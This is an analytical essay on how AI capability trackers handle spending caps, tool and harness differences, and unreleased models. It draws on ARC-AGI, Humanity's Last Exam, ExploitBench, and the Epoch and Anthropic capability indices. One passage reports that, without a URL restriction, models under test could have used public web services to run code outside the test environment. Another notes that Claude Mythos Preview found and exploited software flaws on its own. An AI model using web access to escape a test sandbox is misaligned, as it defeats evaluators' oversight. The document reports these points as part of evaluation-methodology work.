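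In April 2025, the best ARC-AGI-1 score among the public models ARC Prize had tested was 53%. A tracker limited to public models would therefore have put the frontier at 53%, while a tracker without that restriction would have put it at 87.5%.

The setting names are also easy to misread when copying these results into a dataset. ARC Prize's table labels the preview's 6-sample run "high" and its 1,024-sample run "low" because it is describing efficiency. For the released o3, "low" and "medium" describe effort. Matching the two "low" labels would therefore compare the preview's most expensive run with the released model's cheapest.

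The released o3 has no official score at high effort because too many tasks failed to finish. The Decoder reports that the tasks that did finish tended to be the easier ones, so ARC Prize kept the partial results off the leaderboard. The ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard instead counts unfinished tasks as wrong, according to its notes. If a model finishes 60 of 100 tasks and gets 45 right, it scores 75% on the tasks it finished but 45% on the whole test.

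Confusing the dates of the two models called o3 can also distort a trend line. Epoch AI's 2026 data lists o3's publication date as 20 December 2024 and its release date as 16 April 2025, and gives the released version an ECI of 147.1. Epoch AI reports that o1, released on 17 December 2024, led the index for a little over three months. If the released o3's score had been entered under the publication date, o1 would have lost its lead after three days to a model that was not yet available.

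### A dollar limit needs a price

OpenAI never sold the preview, so ARC Prize used another model's price. It switched to o1-pro's price on 24 March 2025 and to o3-pro's price, $80 per million tokens, on 10 December 2025.

ARC Prize has since overwritten the costs it gave in December 2024, but they can be calculated for any price from the token counts. At that time, OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1, the obvious model to borrow a price from. The March price was about $600 per million tokens, based on a row that ARC Prize didn't update in December 2025, which still lists $66,772 for the 6-sample run on the public tasks.

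| Assumed price per million tokens | Semi-private, 6 samples | Public, 6 samples | Semi-private, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 (o1, December 2024) | $2,010 | $6,660 | $342,000 |
| $600 (o1-pro, March 2025) | $20,100 | $66,600 | $3.4 million |
| $80 (o3-pro, December 2025) | $2,680 | $8,880 | $456,000 |

The public run therefore fits within $10,000 at o1's price and at o3-pro's, although the cost listed beside it is $66,772. It qualifies at any price below about $90 per million tokens. If the limit had to cover the public and semi-private runs together, they would qualify at $60 per million tokens, with a total of $8,670, but not at $80, with a total of $11,560.

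The 75.7% result is more of a problem because it took first place. At the March price, it cost twice the limit. A tracker that reapplied the cap whenever the price estimate changed would have removed the record in March 2025 and restored it in December, although the run had not changed. The 1,024-sample run is over the limit in every row and would qualify only at $1.75 per million tokens or less.

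Mixing estimates from different dates also causes errors. After the March change, the news site Data Phoenix put the smaller run at around $200 per task and the larger run, which used 172 times the resources, at $3,400. But 172 times $200 is $34,400. The $3,400 figure is consistent with a cost of $20 per task for the smaller run, based on o1's price, so it was probably left over from December.

The Manifold prediction market question *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set* also applied a restriction roughly in line with the $10,000 limit. The preview had scored 91.5% on those tasks with 1,024 samples and 82.8% with 6. The part of the question with a deadline of 1 January 2025 resolved to "no", which is correct only if the more expensive 1,024-sample run doesn't count. The question's author had already noted that it was unclear how to treat private models with no known price.

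### When an affordable model passed 87.5%

The top score on ARC-AGI-1 reached 87.5% on 20 December 2024 in a tracker that admits results at any price, and almost a year later in one that requires a public model within the spending cap.

The earliest candidate is a preview of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which ARC Prize listed in November 2025. It scored 87.5%, the same as the o3 preview. Its cost was also provisional. According to the notes on its leaderboard, ARC Prize estimated the cost from the price of Gemini 3 Pro and planned to retest the model once Google released it.

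GPT-5.2 Pro passed the mark with 90.5% on 11 December 2025, the day OpenAI released it and 356 days after the o3 announcement. The margin of 3 points is about one standard error for a single run on 100 tasks, so the later model's lead is uncertain, but a rule based on published scores still gives a clear date. GPT-5.2 Pro is one of OpenAI's Pro tiers, so a tracker that plots Pro tiers separately would need another model for this milestone.

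The spending cap and the requirement that the model be public each exclude the o3 preview's 87.5%. The cap alone, with unreleased models admitted, gives the same date of 11 December 2025, or a few weeks earlier if a tie with provisional costs counts. Someone might have passed 87.5% sooner by spending more than $10,000 on a public model, but ARC Prize doesn't do such runs.

The delay is much longer than the gap between the preview's two scores would suggest. The ECI uses the same kind of formula as the mathematics index, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. For ARC-AGI, Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a slope (a in that formula) of 0.21 and a difficulty (b) of 145.4. If those values apply to ARC-AGI-1, the step from 75.7% to 87.5% is worth

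[ln(0.875/0.125) − ln(0.757/0.243)] / 0.21 ≈ 3.9 ECI points.

At the recent rate of 14 points a year, the frontier would advance that far in a little over three months. The actual wait was about three and a half times as long because even the preview's cheaper result was far ahead of what the public could use.

The same formula gives an ECI of about 154.7 for a model expected to score 87.5%. GPT-5.2 Pro, at 155.1, is the first model above that level in Epoch AI's data. The agreement is reassuring, but it is not independent evidence, because the index is calculated partly from ARC-AGI-1 scores.

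### Arguments for and against a cap

Without a cap, the frontier rises faster than the models improve if developers spend more on each record than on the last. This is the best reason for a cap, and also the reason to keep Pro tiers on a separate line. The o3 preview gained almost 12 points from extra attempts with no change to the model. Rising spending may already have affected the trend. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI noted that greater inference compute, heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and reasoning tokens all arrived within the same few months. Each could have contributed to the acceleration Epoch AI found, and a frontier without cost data doesn't show how much.

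ARC Prize's worry about exhaustive search is justified, though it applies less well to o3. Years earlier, simple enumeration of possible programs had scored up to 50% on ARC-AGI-1, well above GPT-4o. But ARC Prize itself argued that the o3 preview's result was more than brute force, because no amount of extra computation would have got GPT-4 to the same score. If so, the cap excluded a real advance along with the expensive sampling.

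Excluding expensive results matters most to people who use trend lines for early warning. The 87.5% result showed in December 2024 what affordable systems could do a year later. If a tracker leaves out such results, its users see new capabilities only once they are cheap, which may be too late to prepare.

A fixed dollar cap doesn't hold effort constant. At $600 per million tokens, $10,000 buys about 17 million tokens, and at $60 it buys about 167 million. As prices fall, developers can use more computation within the same limit, so the frontier under a cap still includes some growth in test-time compute.

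Falling prices can also make an old, unchanged method eligible. At $80 per million tokens, the 1,024-sample run costs about 46 times the limit. If OpenAI had put the preview on sale at that price and then cut the price tenfold every year, the run would have qualified after about 20 months, or after three and a half years with a threefold cut every year. The frontier would then jump only because the price had changed. Customers would benefit, but the model would be no more capable. A company could even choose the date of the jump, because retail prices are a business decision and need not follow the cost of running the model.

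A limit on tokens would avoid changing prices, but a token from a large model takes far more computation than one from a small model. A limit on computation would be better still, if companies disclosed how much they use.

Recording the cost of every result makes it unnecessary to settle on one limit. If cᵢ is the cost of result i, the frontier for a budget c is

F(t, c) = max { sᵢ : dᵢ ≤ t and cᵢ ≤ c }.

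An analyst interested in early warning can set c very high, and a business can set it at what it would pay a person.

Tracking a separate frontier for each budget also captures progress that a single frontier misses. The Decoder reports that o4-mini at low effort scored 21% on ARC-AGI-1 for about five cents per task, while the older o1-pro needed roughly $11 per task for a similar score. The cost fell by a factor of more than 200, but the result doesn't move the overall frontier because o3 had already scored 53%. It could well be a record for a budget of ten cents per task.

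The method depends on costs that stay comparable, and the o3 case shows how quickly a dollar figure goes out of date. If a dataset stores the number of tokens, the price and the date of the price, rather than only a total such as "$66,772", its maintainers can recalculate every cost when prices change.

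## Tools and agent software

A token count measures how much a model wrote, but not which tools it had. A model may use a million tokens just to think, or use some of them to run programs and search the web. A language model on its own only reads and writes, so to use a tool it writes a request, such as a short program or a search query. Software around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. This software is called a scaffold, or harness, and a model working through a task inside one is usually called an agent.

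### What the software adds

In BenchCAD, a benchmark for computer-aided design, a model sees pictures of an industrial part and writes a program that builds the part in three dimensions. The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the model's shape overlaps the original. Anthropic tested two of its models on 1,000 parts, with and without Python, which let them render and check a design before submitting it. Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.379 without Python and 0.650 with it. Its predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 0.356 and 0.610. Python raised the newer model's score by 0.271, far more than its lead over the older model, which was 0.023 without Python and 0.040 with it.

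A harness also controls the format of the model's input. OfficeQA Pro tests how well models answer questions about old US Treasury documents. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 66.2% when Anthropic supplied the documents as extracted text, and 48.1% in a test by the software company Databricks, where the model read images of the pages. The format also affected measured progress. Mythos 5 led Opus 4.8 by 0.9 points with text, while Fable 5, the general-release version of Mythos 5, led it by 9.8 points with images.

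A benchmark score measures a model and its harness together. If a tracker lists only the model, readers can't tell whether a new record came from a better model or from better software.

### The rules at ARC Prize, METR and SWE-bench

On ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, a model receives a puzzle and returns a grid, with no agent harness. ARC Prize leaves extra tools, including code execution, off by default and promises to declare any exception in the published configuration file. It bars web search because a query could leak the semi-private tasks to the web and spoil the test for later models.

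People can submit agents built for these puzzles to a separate Community Leaderboard. ARC Prize reviews the submissions lightly and doesn't verify the scores by default. It may rerun an exceptional open-source entry on the semi-private tasks, and a verified entry can then move to the main leaderboard. Such entries may use the internet and call other companies' models, so a tracker that copies the main leaderboard may include whole systems as well as single models.

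ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive games, so some software, called a harness, has to carry information from one move to the next. ARC Prize uses two harnesses and labels each result with the one it used. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model keep notes. The provider-adapter harness uses the memory features built by the model's own developer.

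METR picks a scaffold for each model from candidates that include ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code and Codex. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Triframe adds an adviser that considers strategy before each action. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and Codex is OpenAI's. METR chooses the scaffold using its small development set. If it ran every scaffold on the test set and kept the best score, part of that score would be due to luck.

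*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) compared these two specialised scaffolds with METR's default ones, using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Neither did better than the defaults. The comparison covers only two models, but it suggests that METR was not understating the models' time horizons by using its own scaffolds.

SWE-bench tests whether a system can fix real problems in Python projects, and its Verified version contains 500 tasks checked by people. According to SWE-bench, the full Verified leaderboard accepts anything from a simple loop to a system that generates several fixes and reviews them. A separate view, *Bash Only*, shows results from running every model in mini-SWE-agent, a basic loop with command-line access. The maintainers make general repairs to this setup but don't tune it to raise scores. As of November 2026, *Bash Only* is the default view for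 Verified, and readers can switch to the full list.

The full leaderboard is harder to interpret because, as *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) points out, submitters did not have to explain how their systems worked. A record there could come from a new model, a better search through the code, or more attempts per problem.

The meaning of "no tools" also varies. SWE-bench uses the phrase for *Bash Only*, although a model with a command line can write and run any program. ARC Prize would count that as tool use. A dataset with a single yes-or-no column for tools would not distinguish between the two meanings.

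### Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions in dozens of subjects, many of them difficult even for specialists. Anthropic runs each model once with reasoning alone and once with web search, page retrieval and code execution, and publishes both scores in the system cards that accompany its new models. The April figures below come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, and the September figures from its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1.

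| System card | Model | No tools | With tools | Gain from tools (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.0% | 53.1% | 13.1 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5 / Mythos 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 |
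| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 |

Tools add 4.1 points to Fable 5.1's score, which is more than its lead over Fable 5 (3.1 points without tools and 1.2 with them). The gap between two models can also be larger than the gain from tools. Mythos Preview beat Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points without tools, while tools added 13.1 points to Opus 4.6.

Because the newer models gain less from tools, excluding tools makes progress look faster. From Opus 4.6 to Fable 5.1, the score rose 20.9 points without tools and 11.9 with them. The measured rate of progress is therefore about 75% higher without tools, whatever dates a tracker gives the two models. Scores have less room to rise as they approach 100%, but the no-tools rise is still 1.7 times as large after converting each score p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), to allow for this.

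One possible explanation is that newer models can recall or work out more of what older ones had to look up. Anthropic also let Mythos Preview use up to 3 million tokens in the run with tools but capped later models at 1 million, which may have held down the later models' scores. The pattern doesn't hold on BenchCAD, where the gain from Python was slightly larger for the newer model.

The tool rule can also decide whether a model sets a record. In June, Mythos 5 beat Mythos Preview by 2.2 points without tools but trailed it by 0.2 with them. A 0.2-point lead is too small to mean much, particularly with unequal token limits. The reversal is clearer on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests how well models locate buttons and other items in screenshots. Mythos 5 led by 8.0 points without tools (87.3% to 79.3%) and trailed by 2.3 with them (90.7% to 93.0%). Anthropic gave Mythos 5 larger images, which probably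 explains some of its lead without tools.

Tool access can also change how different companies' models rank. In the June system card, Gemini 3.1 Pro leads GPT-5.5 on Humanity's Last Exam by 3.0 points without tools, but GPT-5.5 leads by 0.8 points with tools.

With web access, a model may also find the answers online. Anthropic blocks sites known to discuss the exam, has another model review the transcripts, and marks an answer wrong if it came from such a site. In its September tests, it also let models open only web addresses that had already appeared in the conversation. Without this restriction, a model could have used public web services to run its own code outside the test environment. Another company's "with tools" score may rely on a search engine with different restrictions.

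### Two harnesses for GPT-6 Astra

A harness can matter even more than tools. The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, so a player must discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored 7.8%, and OpenAI published its explanation for the low result in July 2026.

According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model still received its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

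OpenAI then changed two settings. It kept the reasoning from one action to the next and replaced dropped messages with a summary (compaction). On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect in its own tests of GPT-6 Astra. These are the semi-private scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

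| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best scores are 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% with the provider adapter, a gap of 37.2 points. With the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scores 34 points higher than it does in the standard harness at maximum effort. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, and the 62.7% run cost $26,098. All twelve runs cost more than the $10,000 that ARC Prize's testing policy allows, but ARC Prize still describes both top scores as state of the art.

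The gap between harnesses is large even compared with the gaps between models. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.6 Sol improved on it by 7.4 points, a fifth of the harness gap. Astra improved on Sol by 54.9 points in the standard harness, which is more than the harness gap.

Many reports of Astra's launch combined the two effects. The technology news site TNW writes in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that outlets widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and that its own launch coverage did the same. Sol's score came from the standard harness. Moving Astra to the provider adapter accounted for 37.2 points of the apparent 92.1-point rise.

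ARC Prize reports the standard harness score to compare models under the same conditions, and it believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with this harness. It also reports the adapter score to show what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. A neutral harness can't easily copy those features because the retained reasoning is hidden from outsiders.

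ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness in which it could write and run code. Astra built its own tools for each game, including a maze solver and a program that predicted how guards would move. ARC Prize regards these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. METR, by contrast, generally gives the professionals whose completion times it measures the same instructions and resources as the agents.

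The standard harness may also understate the performance of models from companies other than OpenAI. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reports a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, compared with a listed score of 30.16%. This is weaker evidence than ARC Prize's own tests, because outside developers can normally practise only on the public games and may tune their software to them. The two scores may therefore not cover the same tasks.

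### No acceleration on WeirdML

Strict limits on software might also hide a change in the speed of progress. WeirdML V2, which scores the accuracy of classification programs that a model writes, allows five submissions and no external tools. It was the only one of Epoch AI's four measures to show no acceleration in April 2026.

Epoch AI first adjusted the accuracies for guessing and for tasks on which a perfect score is impossible:

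adjusted score = max(0, (raw − guessing) / (maximum − guessing)).

For example, if guessing gives 25% and the highest achievable accuracy is 95%, a raw score of 60% becomes 50%. Epoch AI then combined the tasks into an index, much as it did for mathematics, and compared how well different curves predicted later results.

Epoch AI's explanation, that recent training has not focused on work under such limits, is plausible, but the lack of tools can't be the only cause, because recent Claude models improved more on Humanity's Last Exam without tools than with them. The limit of five submissions may matter more, or the tasks may differ from those that developers train on. Running the same models on the same tasks with tools and more submissions would help separate these explanations.

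The index also covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared, which makes the earlier slope hard to estimate. If models arrive at a steady rate and the scores are equally noisy, halving the period multiplies the slope's standard error by about 2.8. The WeirdML result is therefore a reason to doubt that progress sped up everywhere, but it is weak evidence that tool use caused the acceleration elsewhere.

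### A fixed harness or the best available one

BrowseComp tests whether an agent can find obscure information on the web, and its results show how progress in models combines with progress in software. Anthropic ran two models on it, each as a single agent and as a team of agents.

| Model | One agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% |

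A team of Opus 4.8 agents beat a single Mythos 5 agent. Suppose a tracker had recorded only the single Opus 4.8 agent and the Mythos 5 team. The frontier would have risen 9.0 points, which splits into a part from the model and a part from the software:

s(m₂, h₂) − s(m₁, h₁) = [s(m₂, h₁) − s(m₁, h₁)] + [s(m₂, h₂) − s(m₂, h₁)].

Here m₁ and m₂ are the old and new models, and h₁ and h₂ are the old and new harnesses. Changing the model first gives 3.7 points for the model and 5.3 for the harness, while changing the harness first gives 4.8 for the model and 4.2 for the harness. Neither split is uniquely correct, but the harness accounts for about half of the rise in both.

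A fixed harness avoids this mixing, so it is the better choice for measuring progress in models. But no harness suits every model equally. OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning, so a harness that deletes that reasoning tests them under unfamiliar conditions. A harness can also put slow models at a disadvantage. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks with time limits, Anthropic found that the Terminus-2 harness timed out 2.7 times as often as mini-SWE-agent at the same reasoning effort, because of how Terminus-2 waits for commands to finish.

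These problems can understate a new model's ability and exaggerate a later jump. If one model scores far below its ability in a harness and the next model works better in it, the measured frontier stays low and then rises suddenly. This may explain some of Astra's lead over Sol in the standard harness.

Testing each model with the best available harness gives a more realistic picture of what people can do, since programmers use models inside products such as Codex and Claude Code. A Princeton University tracker does this in its timeline for *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, where each point is the best performance any agent achieved with a given model. However, developers build more and better software for popular new models, and few people return to old ones, so the line rises partly because developers have put more work into agents for recent models.

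The effect of harness choice depends on what the fixed harness leaves out. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in OpenAI's Codex, and 81% and 83% in two separate tests with mini-SWE-agent. In METR's comparison of scaffolds, the specialised ones also showed no advantage. In these cases, even the simple harness gave the model a command line and a usable record of its work. The much larger gap on ARC-AGI-3 appeared when a harness removed the model's memory of its own reasoning.

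A tracker that uses the best available harness can still measure how much of a score increase comes from software by running the previous record holder in the new harness. Anthropic did this for its image benchmarks in April 2026, when it retested older models with an expanded set of tools. For the comparison that TNW criticised, the score to compare with Astra's 99.9% is GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the same semi-private games with the provider adapter.

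## Unreleased, restricted and internal models

Anyone with an account can repeat a test of GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness, because OpenAI sells access to the model. Outsiders can't do this with a model that its developer keeps to itself or shares with only a few partners. For such a model, a tracker can rely on the developer's own scores, wait until the model is public, or leave it out.

### Grades of access

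The data behind Epoch AI's May 2026 comparison of open and closed models include an accessibility column, with labels such as "Unreleased", "Hosted access (no API)", "API access" and several kinds of open weights. An API lets software send requests to a model, so a tester can put thousands of questions to it automatically. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has downloaded them can run the model without the developer's help. The table below divides the unreleased end of the scale more finely.

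| Grade | Who can run the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | The developer's staff | PaLM (Google) |
| Evaluators only | Testers the developer invites | The o3 preview (OpenAI) |
| Restricted release | Selected partners, for agreed purposes | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) |
| Hosted product | Anyone, but only through an app or website | Inflection-1 (Inflection AI) |
| Public API | Any paying developer | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) |
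| Downloadable weights | Anyone with suitable hardware, sometimes under licence conditions | Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) |

The word "preview" in a model's name is a poor guide to who could use the model. Google sold API access to Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Anthropic gave only partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI never sold access to the o3 preview.

Testing the public version of a model instead of a restricted one can also affect what a test measures. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the public and restricted versions of one model. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 screens prompts for sensitive subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. Fable 5 can refuse a flagged prompt or pass it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

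ExploitBench shows how much this could matter. The benchmark measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. With safety measures switched off, Mythos 5 completed 132 attacks and Opus 4.8 completed 2, by Anthropic's count. An outsider running the benchmark on Fable 5 could end up measuring refusals, or the performance of Opus 4.8. Fable 5 notifies users when Opus 4.8 is answering, so a careful tester would notice, but a spreadsheet that records only the model's name and score would not show the substitution.

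### Which models each tracker accepts

For the benchmarks it runs itself, Epoch AI reports results only for models it can test. It cites PaLM and Gopher, two large language models from Google and DeepMind, as examples of internal models this rule excludes. The rule doesn't apply to scores Epoch AI collects from leaderboards and developers, so an unreleased model could get an ECI from published results, though this seems to be rare. The May 2026 data include a row for Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, marked "Unreleased", but the row has no ECI.

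Epoch AI sometimes gets early access to models. Its entries for GPT-5.5 include versions labelled "pre-release", although their listed release date is the day the model went on sale. The label suggests that Epoch AI tested the model before launch and then listed the scores under the public version. That is reasonable if the tested and released versions are the same, but the o3 preview showed that they can differ.

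METR publishes a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it is confident in. It doesn't seem to require general availability, since in May 2026 it listed an early version of Mythos Preview. METR also evaluates nonpublic models, so it may know a model's time horizon well before publishing it.

Under the policy in ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC Prize Verified*, ARC Prize publishes its result for an unreleased model no later than 30 days after the model's public release. If the model is already public, the 30 days start when the test ends. Sponsors can't obtain a longer embargo. ARC Prize may publish earlier, as it did with the o3 preview. If a developer never releases a model, no deadline applies, and ARC Prize may never publish the score.

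All three rules lower the measured frontier when the best model is not public. Their effect on the slope depends on when developers held models back. Leaving out PaLM and Gopher lowers the early part of a trend line and makes later progress look faster, while leaving out the restricted models of 2026 lowers the recent part and makes progress look slower. If a dataset leaves out both groups, readers can't know whether its slope is too steep or too shallow without estimating the missing scores.

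### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview and announced that it would not make the model generally available. In tests, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Attackers could use the same ability, so Anthropic gave access only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity. This was the first time Anthropic had published a system card for a model without making it generally available.

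The system card also introduced the Anthropic ECI (AECI), the company's version of Epoch AI's index. The AECI uses the same statistical method and includes Epoch AI's scores for other companies' models. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most internal to Anthropic. Only a few benchmarks and models link the internal data to the public data, so Anthropic warns against comparing AECI values directly with public ECI values.

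To look for a change of pace, Anthropic keeps the best configuration of each of its models and drops every model that doesn't advance its frontier. It then picks a break point, fits one straight line to the models before the break and another to those after it, and calculates

slope ratio = later slope / earlier slope.

A ratio of 1 means no change, and a ratio of 2 means progress has doubled in speed. Anthropic tried a break point at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The table shows the lowest and highest results, with slopes in AECI points per year.

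| Break at | Earlier slope | Later slope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The two earlier slopes are almost identical, so the disagreement comes from the later ones. Opus 4.6 came out 61 days, or a sixth of a year, before the announcement of Mythos Preview, so each extra index point for Mythos Preview adds 6 points a year to the slope of the line between them. Opus 4.5 came out 134 days before the announcement, so each extra point adds only 2.7 points a year to the slope from there.

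Mythos Preview's score on the index could well be off by a few points. Anthropic describes the error bars as large, because few of the benchmarks in the index are hard enough to pin down the model's score. Anthropic calls the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty. It used the ones it regularly tracks, but acknowledges that another reasonable selection could have made the model look stronger or weaker.

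Anthropic also tested the result by removing groups of benchmarks and models, and by refitting the index as of each earlier release to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. An upward bend remained, but its size varied significantly, so the evidence for some acceleration is stronger than the evidence for any particular ratio. Based on interviews with the people involved, Anthropic attributed the gain to advances by human researchers rather than to help from AI. It gave external reviewers some further detail but kept the research confidential, so the public can't check the explanation.

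The jump appears to have been a single step. In September 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 an AECI of 159.5 and Mythos 5.1 one of 162.0. That rise of 2.5 points in roughly three months equals about 10 points a year, much closer to the old pace than to 67.4. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had moved the trend line up once without making it permanently steeper. A trend fitted in April to the steepest version of the data would therefore have given a very poor forecast.

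### Opus 4.7, a release that didn't count

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. Quartz (2026) called Opus 4.7 the company's most capable generally available model, but reported that Anthropic admitted it was "less broadly capable" than Mythos Preview.

In the system card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line to its frontier models up to Opus 4.6. The line rose by 13.6 AECI points a year. Opus 4.7 scored about 1.0 point above it, and Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above it. Because Mythos Preview had come first and scored higher, Opus 4.7 didn't count as a frontier advance and had no effect on the slope ratio. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, accepted this conclusion "if one includes" Mythos.

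That condition makes a large difference to the measured pace. If Opus 4.6 scored exactly on the old line, each new model's gain over it is the line's rise since then plus the model's distance above the line.

| Next frontier model | Gain since Opus 4.6 | Days | Points a year | Ratio to 13.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (restricted models count) | 8.1 | 61 | 48 | 3.6 |
| Opus 4.7 (public models only) | 3.6 | 70 | 19 | 1.4 |

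The first row doesn't match Anthropic's slope of 67.4 because this calculation is simpler than Anthropic's two-line fit. The speed of Anthropic's progress more than tripled if restricted models count, but rose by about 40% if they don't. That 40% increase comes entirely from Opus 4.7 scoring one point above the line, and Anthropic regards a difference of that size as within the error bars of the old trend.

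Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, was also excluded because Anthropic again found that the new model did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic did count Mythos 5 as an advance because it scored modestly higher. The same model became publicly available as Fable 5 on 9 June, 63 days after Mythos Preview was announced. A trend line of only Anthropic's public models would therefore show a similar jump about two months later.

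How Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 suggests that its rule for what counts as an advance is not entirely settled. In July, Anthropic gave Opus 5 an AECI of 162.1, the highest it had measured, and Mythos 5 an AECI of 161.3. It described the two as statistically indistinguishable and plotted Opus 5 as a non-frontier model. In September, it called Opus 5 its previous frontier and counted Mythos 5.1 as an advance on it. The index values had changed slightly by then, with Opus 5 leading Mythos 5 by 1.27 points and Mythos 5.1 leading Opus 5 by 1.25. The second lead is no larger than the first, and the intervals overlap in both cases. Epoch AI counts any strictly higher score as a record, which lets in some tiny advances but is easy to apply consistently.

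### The same weeks on Epoch AI's frontier

Epoch AI's table of 1 September 2026 doesn't include Mythos Preview. The table's frontier runs from GPT-5.4 Pro (158.55, on 5 March) to GPT-5.5 Pro (161.71, on 23 April) to Claude Fable 5 (162.48, on 9 June). Opus 4.7 is not on this frontier either, because it scored 155.93, less than GPT-5.4 Pro, which anyone could buy. Restricted access therefore doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 missed the record here.

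A lack of data probably doesn't explain why Mythos Preview is absent. Anthropic says Epoch AI tested the model before the April announcement, and the system card reports scores on well over four public benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, GPQA Diamond and Terminal-Bench.

The missing value can be roughly estimated from the AECI figures, where Mythos Preview is about 4.5 points above Opus 4.7 after allowing for the nine days between them. If the difference were the same on the public index, Mythos Preview would have an ECI of about 160.4. It would then have taken the record from GPT-5.4 Pro on 7 April and lost it to GPT-5.5 Pro 16 days later.

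If that guess is 2 points too high, Mythos Preview never held the record, and if it is 2 points too low, the model held the record until Fable 5 arrived in June. Anthropic's 95% interval for the similar Mythos 5 is about 8 points wide, so all three outcomes are plausible. Still, it seems clear that excluding the model changed Epoch AI's frontier far less than it changed Anthropic's, because OpenAI released a public model of similar strength within weeks, and a frontier that covers every company can use that model instead.

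### Results that companies choose to announce

Most internal models never get a system card. Outsiders learn about them when the developer wants to announce something, so any results that trackers admit from these models are ones the developer chose to announce.

OpenAI announced in July 2025 that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The problems were new and people outside OpenAI had written them, which makes the result more convincing than a score on an old benchmark. But OpenAI decided whether to make the result public. If the model had solved only two problems, OpenAI might not have announced it, and trackers would have had no failure to record.

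An unreleased model also produced the mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI posted in October 2026. Retraction Watch reported that month, in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, that the 722 manuscripts contained solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), put the number of problems OpenAI had tried at about 4,000, which means the model made progress on roughly 9% of them. That rate is a better measure of how often the model succeeds than the 372 successes, which show what it can do at its best. The rate still depends on which problems OpenAI chose, so it can't be compared with another model's rate on a different set.

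Selective announcements can produce a record without any progress. Suppose an internal model is exactly as good as the current record holder on ten benchmarks, and that random error gives it a 50% chance of scoring higher on each one. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one new record is

1 − 0.5¹⁰ = 99.9%.

If the developer announces only the records, trackers that accept them will show an advance on about five benchmarks, even though the two models are equally capable. Trackers need the other scores to correct for this. Anthropic's system cards are better in this respect because they report a broad set of results, including some on which the new model does worse than an older one.

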